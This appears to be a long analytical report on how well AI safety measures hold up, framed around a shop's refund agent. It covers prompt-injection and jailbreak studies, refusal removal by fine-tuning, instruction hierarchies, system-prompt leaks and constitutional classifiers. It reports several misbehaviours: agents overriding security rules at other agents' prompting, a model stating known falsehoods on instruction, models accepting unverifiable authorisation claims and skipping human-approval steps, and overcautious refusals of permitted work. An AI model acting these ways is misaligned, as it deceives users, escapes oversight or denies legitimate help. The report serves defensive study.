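The smaller versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, give another reason for doubt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for all three on attacks hidden in emails, files and other outside content. They rank the models in the opposite order to Anthropic's results:

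| Model | OpenAI's test: average success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the rankings can be compared. A shop that wanted the most resistant version would choose Luna based on OpenAI's figures and Sol based on Anthropic's. The rankings may differ because the smaller models are less able to carry out the instructions in GPT-Red's more elaborate attacks, but this is a guess.

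OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra. In the company's own tests of indirect attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the failure rate about eighteenfold. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like real progress on attacks written by people. However, Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, so software outside the model may account for some of the improvement.

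GPT-Red has had less practice at multi-message attacks, at attacks through images and at persuading models to give harmful help. Multi-message attacks matter most to the shop, because a customer who argues for a refund over ten emails is running one.

### The same weights in a browser and in a coding agent

A model can also resist attacks well in one kind of product and badly in another. For *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and gave agents tasks of four to twelve steps on them. He planted 56 handwritten attacks in the pages. The attacks fell into eight categories, and some were based on descriptions in published papers.

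In Saban's study, none of 140 attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and Saban gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the true success rate. These figures exclude a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment, which accounted for both successes in the raw count of 2 in 158. The whole study has 793 episodes, but 564 of them were single-step tests of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so only the 140 attacks are evidence about the newer models.

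Saban also varied the system prompt to find out where the resistance came from. Of the four prompts he tried, one didn't mention safety, one told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on the page, and the strictest told it that all page content was untrusted. No attack succeeded under any of them, and Saban concluded that the resistance is in the weights. That is probably right for these attacks, but he varied the prompt only for the two Claude models, with 24 episodes each, and not for GPT-5.4. Zero successes in 24 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

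The attacks were also fairly weak, because Saban wrote them without using a program to improve them against the target. He did try one automated search, with five attempts per case and about $10 of computing, and it found nothing in 100 runs. He says stronger automated attackers might succeed. In separate runs with malicious text placed in a page's ordinary content, the newer models at least began to comply in 5 of 20 cases.

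Saban then tested the same two models as coding agents, giving them malicious skill files. Skill files are instruction documents that extend what an agent can do. One attack, which hid the harmful step in a long checklist of ordinary ones, worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 attempts. Saban reports an average success rate of 33.3% across the three attacks he tried on that model, which means the other two never worked. On GPT-5.4, the best attack succeeded 79% of the time, and the average over six attacks was 66.8%.

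Saban's explanation is that safety training covers browser attacks better because developers and researchers have concentrated on them. But the comparison changes more than the setting. A skill file, unlike a web page, exists to give the agent instructions, so a model that follows one is partly behaving as intended. The attacks and the method of judging success also differed. The result is still a serious warning against relying on a general claim that a model resists prompt injection. A shop whose agent reads both emails and instruction files would need a separate measure of resistance for each.

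### When the attacker is as capable as the defender

Google DeepMind's agent-swarm study varied the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker can add text to the last tool result. The attacker succeeds if the agent then makes a specific, unrelated tool call with the right inputs, such as recording blood pressure readings.

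Most tests use obviously harmful goals, which a model may refuse because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise have obeyed the planted text. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure only whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source. This makes the test harder for the defender, but it matches the shop's situation, because issuing refunds is a normal part of the agent's work and the tool call for an improper refund looks just like the one for a proper refund.

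The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents working in eight pairs. Each pair started with a different strategy, and the agents could post notes and see the best attempts so far. Each agent could test up to 20 attacks on the target, which allowed 320 in total per scenario. Google switched off the protections it normally runs outside its models, and the attackers could not see the defender's reasoning. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defender held out:

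| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the newest and most capable of the four, also resisted every attack from the two older Flash models. A tester using only those attackers could have reported a perfect score. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget, so the extra queries were still exposing new weaknesses quickly.

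The 100% result also depends on hiding Argon's reasoning. When the Gemini 3.8 Flash attackers could see it, Argon resisted 92% of the scenarios. In a further experiment with hidden reasoning, the rate for Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash was 99.1%.

Kurakin and colleagues read through the attackers' work and found that Argon converged faster on promising strategies and was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required. Argon also scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while none of the other attackers in that comparison scored above 54.4%. If skill in attacking rises with general capability, a resistance score will become less reliable as attackers gain access to stronger models, even though the defender's weights stay the same.

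Few real attackers could test 320 messages against the exact model they are targeting. In another experiment, Google left its outer defences on and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios with openly harmful goals. A variant of the swarm attack, run by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with 25 queries per scenario, broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of the 80. In the table above, attacks on the same model succeeded in almost every scenario.

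### Removing refusals with more training

Training can remove refusals as well as add them, and developers remove them deliberately when they want to measure what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse. In two scenarios simulating a social media manipulation campaign, the helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32, while the finished Opus 5 refused both. Both versions could run much of the campaign, and refusal training only changed whether the model would do so.

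Outsiders can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, but by less.

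One reason is that refusal training can be shallow. In later work on open-weight models, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, such as the opening words of an apology. If a response starts some other way, the model tends to continue much as it would have before safety training, so an attacker has only a small change to undo.

These experiments used older models. A company that hosts fine-tuning can also screen the examples and test the result before releasing it. Nobody can do that for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can train it on their own computers. For the shop, accidental damage is more likely than an attack. If it fine-tunes a model on five years of its own customer emails to get the tone right, it should repeat all the safety tests.

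### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can easily restore an ability that is still in the weights. Adding one the model never acquired is harder, so some researchers filter the pretraining data instead of relying on refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology (knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons) from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

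Rathi and Radford (2026) extended data filtering from whole documents to individual tokens in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens instead of documents preserved more of the knowledge the models were supposed to keep. Filtering also worked better in larger models. The researchers estimated that it set their largest model back in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have.

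Filtering dangerous information out of the training data limits only what the model memorises. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use such information when it appeared in the context window, for example through a search tool. An agent with web access may therefore recover much of the information that the filter removed.

Filtering also does not help enforce the shop's refund rule. A refund agent has to know how refunds work, and issuing an improper refund takes no special knowledge that a developer could remove. Filtering suits harms that depend on rare expertise, such as making a weapon, but it cannot teach a model whom to obey.

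### What resistance costs honest users

A model can improve its safety score by refusing more requests. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for this with tests of general ability and a set of legitimate requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and reports that the GPT-Red training did not worsen its results on either.

The trade-off does show up in Anthropic's tests of its coding agents, which use 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as analysing the output of a security test, each run ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 89.0%, but helped with 99.8% of the permitted ones. Opus 5's balance would be better for most businesses, because honest requests far outnumber malicious ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests like these were malicious, Sonnet 5 would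 stop about three more of them than Opus 5 but fail to help about 800 more honest users. That second number would be smaller in practice, because real traffic contains far fewer borderline requests than the test.

A model that resists prompt injection may also drop legitimate content that looks like an instruction. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) describes a task in which a model translates product reviews, one of which contains a planted command. The model can obey the command, translate it, or leave it out. A normal security test counts the last two as equally safe, although leaving the command out makes the translation incomplete.

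The Illinois researchers and their Amazon colleagues built 1,168 examples that distinguish the three outcomes, and ran them on 48 combinations of models and defences. No combination scored well on both security and keeping the content. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, resisted 47.8% of planted instructions and kept the content 96.5% of the time. With SecAlign training, it resisted 99.3% of planted instructions but kept the content 71% of the time.

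More training recovered much of the loss. The researchers trained a SecAlign model further to prefer translating or otherwise processing the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training left out, the share of content kept rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed above 99%. The trade-off therefore seems to come partly from what developers choose to reward. In the shop, the same fault might lead an agent to skip a customer's sentence, "please refund the second item only", because it reads like a command.

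### Changes from one version to the next

New versions have mostly become more resistant. The swarm study is good evidence because it kept the attackers, scenarios and number of queries the same. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked with 150 queries, resistance rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Argon itself. Saban cites Anthropic's figures for a browser attack test, where the share of scenarios breached fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says its newer Mythos 5.1 is its most resistant model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark.

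The gains are uneven, though, and an upgrade can weaken one behaviour while improving others. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but that it also refuses legitimate ones more often and is slightly more willing to follow a harmful system prompt. Sonnet 4.6, which made the large gain in browsers, still failed every time against Saban's best coding attack.

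According to a company statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in its recent GPT-6.2 models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. thezvi adds that this was only a partial repair. Moving a refusal boundary is quicker than retraining a model to recognise new attacks, but it can make the model refuse honest users whose requests fall near the boundary.

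## Experiments on safety instructions in system prompts

A system prompt affects a model's behavior only because post-training taught the model to follow system prompts. A test of a rule in the prompt therefore measures both the prompt's wording and how strongly the model tends to follow system prompts. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing either the weights or the prompt while keeping the other fixed. OpenAI has published a good experiment that changes the weights, and Anthropic has published several that change the prompt.

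### A ranking of who may instruct the model

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the first version ranked the system message, written by the model's provider, above the user's messages, and ranked tool results last, as untrusted text. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the provider and the user, where the shop's refund rule would normally go.

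Guo and colleagues define the ranking of roles with an exact procedure. It starts with every response the model could give and goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest. At each role, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that role's instructions. If none do, it ignores those instructions.

So the agent replies in Spanish if a customer asks, because a Spanish reply can also respect the refund limit, but it does not pay $400 without approval when a customer tells it to. If a customer makes both requests in one email, the formula taken literally discards both, although Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions. The ranking does not help with the false claims of approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, because those claims are not instructions.

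Like Anthropic's constitution, this definition is only a target for training. To meet it, the model has to work out which role each piece of text came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this more by style than by label. Wallace and colleagues describe a GPT-Red attack in which a search result imitated the target model's own reasoning and cited an invented policy. The model then continued as if the reasoning were its own. Models have also made similar mistakes without being attacked. In an OpenAI evaluation, agents took messages from other agents as permission to override written security rules.

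### Training on tasks that a program can mark

Training a model to respect the ranking of instructions is difficult. A model that breaks a rule may have ranked the instructions wrongly, or it may have just failed at a hard task, and training that treats both failures alike teaches it the wrong thing. If another language model grades the responses, the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing to discuss passwords at all, which keeps any password safe but doesn't help users.

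Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a public set of training tasks, to avoid these problems. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions, and a short Python program can grade each one. A high-ranking message might require that the reply be valid JSON (a standard data format), that it contain the word "kiwi", or that it never reveal a PIN. Some tasks combine up to six such rules. In others, an attacker has reworded a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

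Each task has a blank where a low-ranking message goes. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the blank, tests it on the model in training, gets the program's result and revises the message until its budget runs out. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass. The program checks only whether an answer follows the high-ranking rule, so the attacker's message cannot change what counts as correct. Unlike GPT-Red, this attacker does not learn, but its attacks still get harder during training because it revises them against a model that is improving.

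OpenAI tried this on GPT-5-Mini. The average share of conflicts that the model handled correctly across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so attackers still succeeded roughly one time in eight. The share rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between a developer and a user, which matter most to the shop, and stayed at 86% on conflicts between the system message and the developer's message.

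Training on tasks about kiwis and PINs also made the model safer. Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt and sent the model requests that might lead to harm. With the same policy in place, the model gave unsafe responses 6.6% of the time before the training and 0.7% afterwards. This is the clearest evidence that the strength of a safety prompt comes largely from training, so the shop could get quite different protection from the same sentence on two different models.

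The training slightly lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on realistic chat questions, from 71% to 66%, and its score for how much users would like its style, from 0.46 to 0.40. It did not lower the model's scores on science and mathematics questions.

### A kind of conflict that the training sets lacked

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals, which are what the model should accomplish, and constraints, which limit how it does so. "Summarise this email" is a goal and "in three bullet points" is a constraint. IH-Challenge and HieraSuite, a similar training set from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contain conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but Chen and colleagues found none between two goals. The shop would have a conflict between goals if it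 asked its agent to summarise an email and the email contained an instruction to do something else instead.

They filled the gap with 9,544 examples, each made of a system message and a user message that ask the model to process each other's text. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's message without following it. Customers are unlikely to write such prompts, but the examples isolate the skill of treating lower-ranking text as material to process.

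Chen and colleagues trained two open-weight models on these examples and tested them on four benchmarks of realistic conflicts, in six languages. They scored each model by dividing its performance with a conflict by its performance on the same task without one. The score rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. In one test, the original Qwen model was supposed to analyse a software project and tried to run an installation command it found in the project's files. After training, it summarised the project and asked before installing anything.

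Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite raised the scores by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with training on that part alone. However, the combined set had 15,850 examples rather than 6,306, so some of the gain may have come from having more training data. Chen and colleagues also report that in a few cases a model did better with a conflict than without one, which they interpret as a sign of overdefence. They did not test attacks adapted to the newly trained models, and the large gains may shrink against such attacks.

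### Opposition, extra rules and long conversations

In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) tested 16 models that accept images as well as text. They wrote 22 kinds of system-message rules and paired each rule with a conflicting version. The models differed most when users contradicted the rules. Obedience fell sharply in the open-weight models but stayed stable in the best proprietary ones. Every model did worst on rules that depend on the content of an image, such as holding a refund if the customer's photo shows an undamaged product.

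Yeo and Kim also found that adding system messages substantially lowered the models' accuracy on the underlying task. A shop that keeps adding sentences to its prompt may therefore get worse answers to ordinary questions.

Extra rules also give the model more chances to break one. If a model followed each of ten rules 98% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all ten in about 82% of replies. Real failures probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would make that figure somewhat higher. A vendor who reports 98% adherence should still say whether that is per rule or per reply.

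Models also lose track of instructions when nobody is trying to make them break the rules. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following instructions in long conversations. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by more than 11% as conversations grew longer. In conversations where the user added or replaced instructions, it fell by more than 9%. These instructions came from the user, so the experiment measures how well models follow a rule over time, not whether they prioritize the system prompt over a customer. Models might follow a system prompt rule for longer because it has higher priority, but they can still lose track of it as the conversation grows.

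A better test would combine a long conversation, a customer who contradicts the rules and tools that can do damage. *IHDec* (2026), which proposes a way to strengthen the hierarchy while a model writes its answer, reports that no existing benchmark combined these features. As a partial substitute, the researchers lengthened the dialogues in an older benchmark. For the safety tests, they put harmless user messages in front of 3,450 dialogues, turning two-message exchanges into four-message ones. This tests whether a model still follows its rules after some small talk, which is easier than following them while a customer argues for a refund over ten emails.

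Anthropic's reviewers read long test conversations with Claude Fable 5.1. They found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They consider keeping safety judgements steady through a long conversation an area for further work.

Adaptive attackers also do better against prompted rules. On the IH-Challenge tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker broke more rules when it revised its message after each result than when it made the same number of separate attempts. A benchmark with one prewritten contradiction per rule is therefore close to a best case for the model.

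### The same weights with and without a safety prompt

Anthropic's system cards report the opposite experiment from OpenAI's, with the weights fixed and the prompt changed. Anthropic tests each new model with no system prompt through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. It then tests the model on claude.ai, its chat product, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, which includes safety instructions. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with the API figure first.

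| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests answered harmlessly | 96.34% → 98.54% | 96.94% → 98.51% | 94.67% → 99.53% |
| Acceptable but sensitive requests refused | 0.09% → 0.47% | 0.01% → 0.49% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Conversations about self-harm handled appropriately | 69% → 90% | 58% → 96% | 60% → 94% |
| Conversations about child safety handled appropriately | 86% → 99% | 88% → 96% | 84% → 100% |

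The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the conversations, another Claude model plays a user and follows a brief that Anthropic's policy experts wrote, usually pushing gradually towards something harmful. The margins of error for the self-harm conversations are wide (14 points for Fable 5.1 without the prompt and 7 points with it), but the rise from 60% to 94% is too big to be noise.

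The claude.ai system prompt cut Opus 5's rate of harmful answers to single requests by about 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%. It cut Fable 5.1's rate by a factor of more than eleven. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the worst score of the five Claude models in Anthropic's comparison, but on claude.ai it came within 0.01 points of the best. Software that the shop builds on the API does not get Anthropic's prompt, so a buyer who reads only the claude.ai scores would learn little about how the model behaves in that software. Anthropic urges developers to write comparable safeguards.

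The prompt did not help in conversations about election misuse, where Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 91% both with and without it. Similarly, Saban's four system prompts made no difference to how Claude models handled malicious web pages. A prompt seems to help most where training has not settled how the model behaves and the developer can describe the better behaviour in a sentence.

The self-harm results fit this explanation, since Anthropic had added specific sentences to the prompt before each release. For Opus 5, these included directions to avoid naming methods, to keep replies concise where appropriate and to make clear that Claude cannot diagnose mental illness. But Anthropic found that Fable 5 sometimes agreed with users that self-harm was an effective way of coping, and that instructions in the prompt did less to change this than other faults. It suggested addressing the problem in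 training. Three months later, Fable 5.1 still had a version of the same fault, and a new sentence about it in the prompt only partly fixed it.

These comparisons are imperfect. The API figures for Opus 5 mix runs with and without extended reasoning, while on claude.ai it is always on. Fable 5's claude.ai figures in the June card come from runs with classifiers active and some requests passed to another model, so software outside the model may explain part of the gain. In September, Anthropic revised Fable 5's claude.ai score on single harmful requests from 98.51% to 99.54%, and it attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. The Fable 5.1 comparison is the most reliable, because the model ran with reasoning on in both settings and without the extra safeguards.

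Even for Fable 5.1, Anthropic compared an entire product prompt with no prompt, so the figures do not show which sentences in the prompt had an effect. It also wrote some of those sentences in response to faults its reviewers had found in the same round of testing, so the gains may be smaller on problems the reviewers did not look for.

### A prompt does not carry over to the next model

The effect of a sentence in a system prompt depends on the model's weights, so it can change when the developer upgrades the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, recommends reviewing any system prompt written for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. It warns that caution can build up across an agent's instructions, so that the agent asks for approvals it does not need or holds back routine work. A reminder that an older model needed may make a newer one hesitate over a $20 refund.

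Some instructions also fail outright. Fable 5.2 has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. This instruction is unrelated to safety, but its failure illustrates why developers should test every important sentence in a prompt on the model that will run it.

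Anthropic advises developers to apply prompt edits only to new conversations with Fable 5.2. A request that resumes a stored conversation under an altered prompt can fail with an error. To correct a conversation already under way, the developer has to put the new instruction in the latest turn or, where the service allows it, add a system message at that point.

### When the operator's prompt makes the model worse

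A model that obeys its system prompt will also obey a bad one. Anthropic tested this with MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or system prompt. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was less honest than the Claude models Anthropic had released since Claude Mythos Preview.

The drop occurred because the model was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for false statements. It wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified these claims as false, but it made them anyway because the prompt asked for them and it judged that they would cause little harm.

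Moon-landing stories may be harmless, and a game company might want a character who believes them. It is less clear what the model would do if a shop instructed it to tell customers, falsely, that the law allows refunds only within seven days. The instruction hierarchy does not protect the customer, because it ranks the shop above the customer. Only a higher-ranking rule or the model's own training could prevent the lie. A high adherence score therefore means that the model will follow the operator's instructions, which is good for safety only if those instructions are safe.

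Anthropic's automated audit of the same model also had mixed results, which bear directly on the refund rule. The audit ran about 4,100 investigations, in which one AI model probed another in simulated situations. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore limits that an operator or user had written into the prompt. However, it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, and slightly more likely to bypass steps that required human approval.

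The shop's rule limits refunds but makes an exception for those a manager has approved. A model can become more faithful to the limit and also easier to persuade that the exception applies. A test that contains only direct contradictions, such as "ignore the limit", would show the improvement but not the new weakness. The shop should also test the model with emails whose senders accept the limit but falsely claim that a manager approved the refund.

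### Why a prompt is not a secret

Some developers put confidential information in the system prompt and add an instruction never to reveal it. The secret is then in the model's context window, and only the model's trained obedience to that instruction keeps it out of a reply. Guo and colleagues include this problem in IH-Challenge, with tasks about hiding passwords, parts of passwords and the system message itself.

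The training made leaks rarer but did not eliminate them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a tutoring system's prompt contains the answer to a mathematics question, and the user tries to extract it. The model may give hints but must not reveal the answer. With the answer in the system message, GPT-5-Mini withheld it in 96% of cases before the training and 99% afterwards. A 99% success rate is excellent for a tutor but poor for protecting a password, because a single leak is enough for someone to post it online. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would get the password about 63% of the time.

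It is safer to write a system prompt on the assumption that customers will read it. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for claude.ai, so the prompt that raised Fable 5's score on conversations about self-harm from 58% to 96% did not need to be hidden to work. However, the simulated users in that test followed a brief, so the result does not show how well the prompt would work against someone who had studied it for gaps.

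Publishing the shop's prompt lets a person set up a copy of the agent on the same model and practice attacks on it as often as they like, without sending the shop any suspicious emails. This weakens any protection that comes from limiting a customer's attempts. Keeping the prompt private is reasonable because it slows such a person down a little, but the shop should not rely on it.

The shop can at least make sure a leak reveals nothing valuable. Passwords and access keys belong in the software that runs the tools, where the model never sees them. So does information that would embarrass the shop or help a customer bargain, such as an instruction to offer a 20% discount to anyone who threatens to leave. If the agent needs such a figure for one customer, the software can look up only that one, so the figures for everyone else stay out of the conversation.

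## Experiments on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

System prompts and trained refusals both work through the main model's weights, so an attacker who gets that model to write a harmful reply has defeated both. A classifier with its own weights can still block the reply.

### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) is the most detailed published account of how to build such a classifier. The method starts with a document, called a constitution, that lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. This document is separate from the constitution Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and common medications. Without the allowed list, the classifier would tend to treat any chemistry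 question as suspicious.

A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies to each. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and a model generates further attacks. Sharma and colleagues add harmless questions from contractors and train a language model to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones. When a new danger appears, they can edit the document and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

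Their system has an input classifier, which reads the user's message, and an output classifier, which reads the main model's reply. The output classifier's task is harder because users see the reply as the model writes it, and the software can't take words back. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. Late in training, Sharma and colleagues grade the classifier on its highest estimate so far instead of its latest one, because in real use a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply.

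Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more honest users. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public collection of longer chats. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

The product also needs a rule for handling flagged requests. It can block the request or pass it to a less capable model, so that an honest user still gets an answer and an attacker gets a less useful one.

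### The 2025 experiments

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of their classifiers by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

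One report seemed to show an attack getting past the classifier, but the classifier had flagged the reply. The fault was in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the flag.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts, including some unlike any in the training data, from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

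The 4.4% comes from a prepared set of attacks, so it may not reflect how well the classifiers withstand new ones. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants did after that. Anthropic counted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. An attacker with a 60% chance of a good answer at each of ten steps would get good answers at all ten only 0.6% of the time. This figure treats the steps as independent, but a method that works at one step may well work at the next. The argument also doesn't carry over to the shop, which loses $400 the first time an attack succeeds.

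### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first identified two kinds of attack that the older design missed. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through innocent text, which got past the input classifier. Others had the model answer in code words, which got past the output classifier because it checked answers without the questions.

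Such tricks also make the main model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse answers, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues responded by having one classifier evaluate the reply together with the question. This took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first stage can have many false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself.

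In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while writing, and calculates a weighted sum that it converts into a probability of harm. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole reply flagged. They also gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest probability of harm, because a harmful reply often starts just like a harmless one.

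The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination performed better than either one alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

The next table compares the designs. A high-risk break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

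| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk breaks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The older design added about 24% to the cost of running the model, while the new one adds less than 1%.

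The gain in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four breaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade in the third row, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt copy of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

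### A million harmless requests

Out of a million harmless requests, a 0.05% refusal rate would wrongly stop 500, a 0.38% rate would stop 3,800, and the prototype's 44% rate would stop 440,000. The 0.05% figure also includes requests that deserved to be stopped, so the false-alarm rate is somewhat lower.

Suppose that ten dangerous requests arrive along with the million harmless ones, and that the classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests. It would flag about 510 requests, of which nine or ten would be dangerous. About 98% of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong, even though the classifier is right about more than 99.9% of requests. A company that banned every flagged account would mostly be banning honest customers, so the response to a single flag has to be mild.

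False alarms also accumulate for heavy users. If they fell at random, someone whose coding agent sends 200 requests a day would face at least one on about 10% of days. In practice they depend on the subject of the requests, so a biology teacher will get far more of them than a novelist, a difference that an average over all traffic doesn't show.

### Two products with the same weights

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved organisations. A difference between their results on the same test should therefore come from the safeguards.

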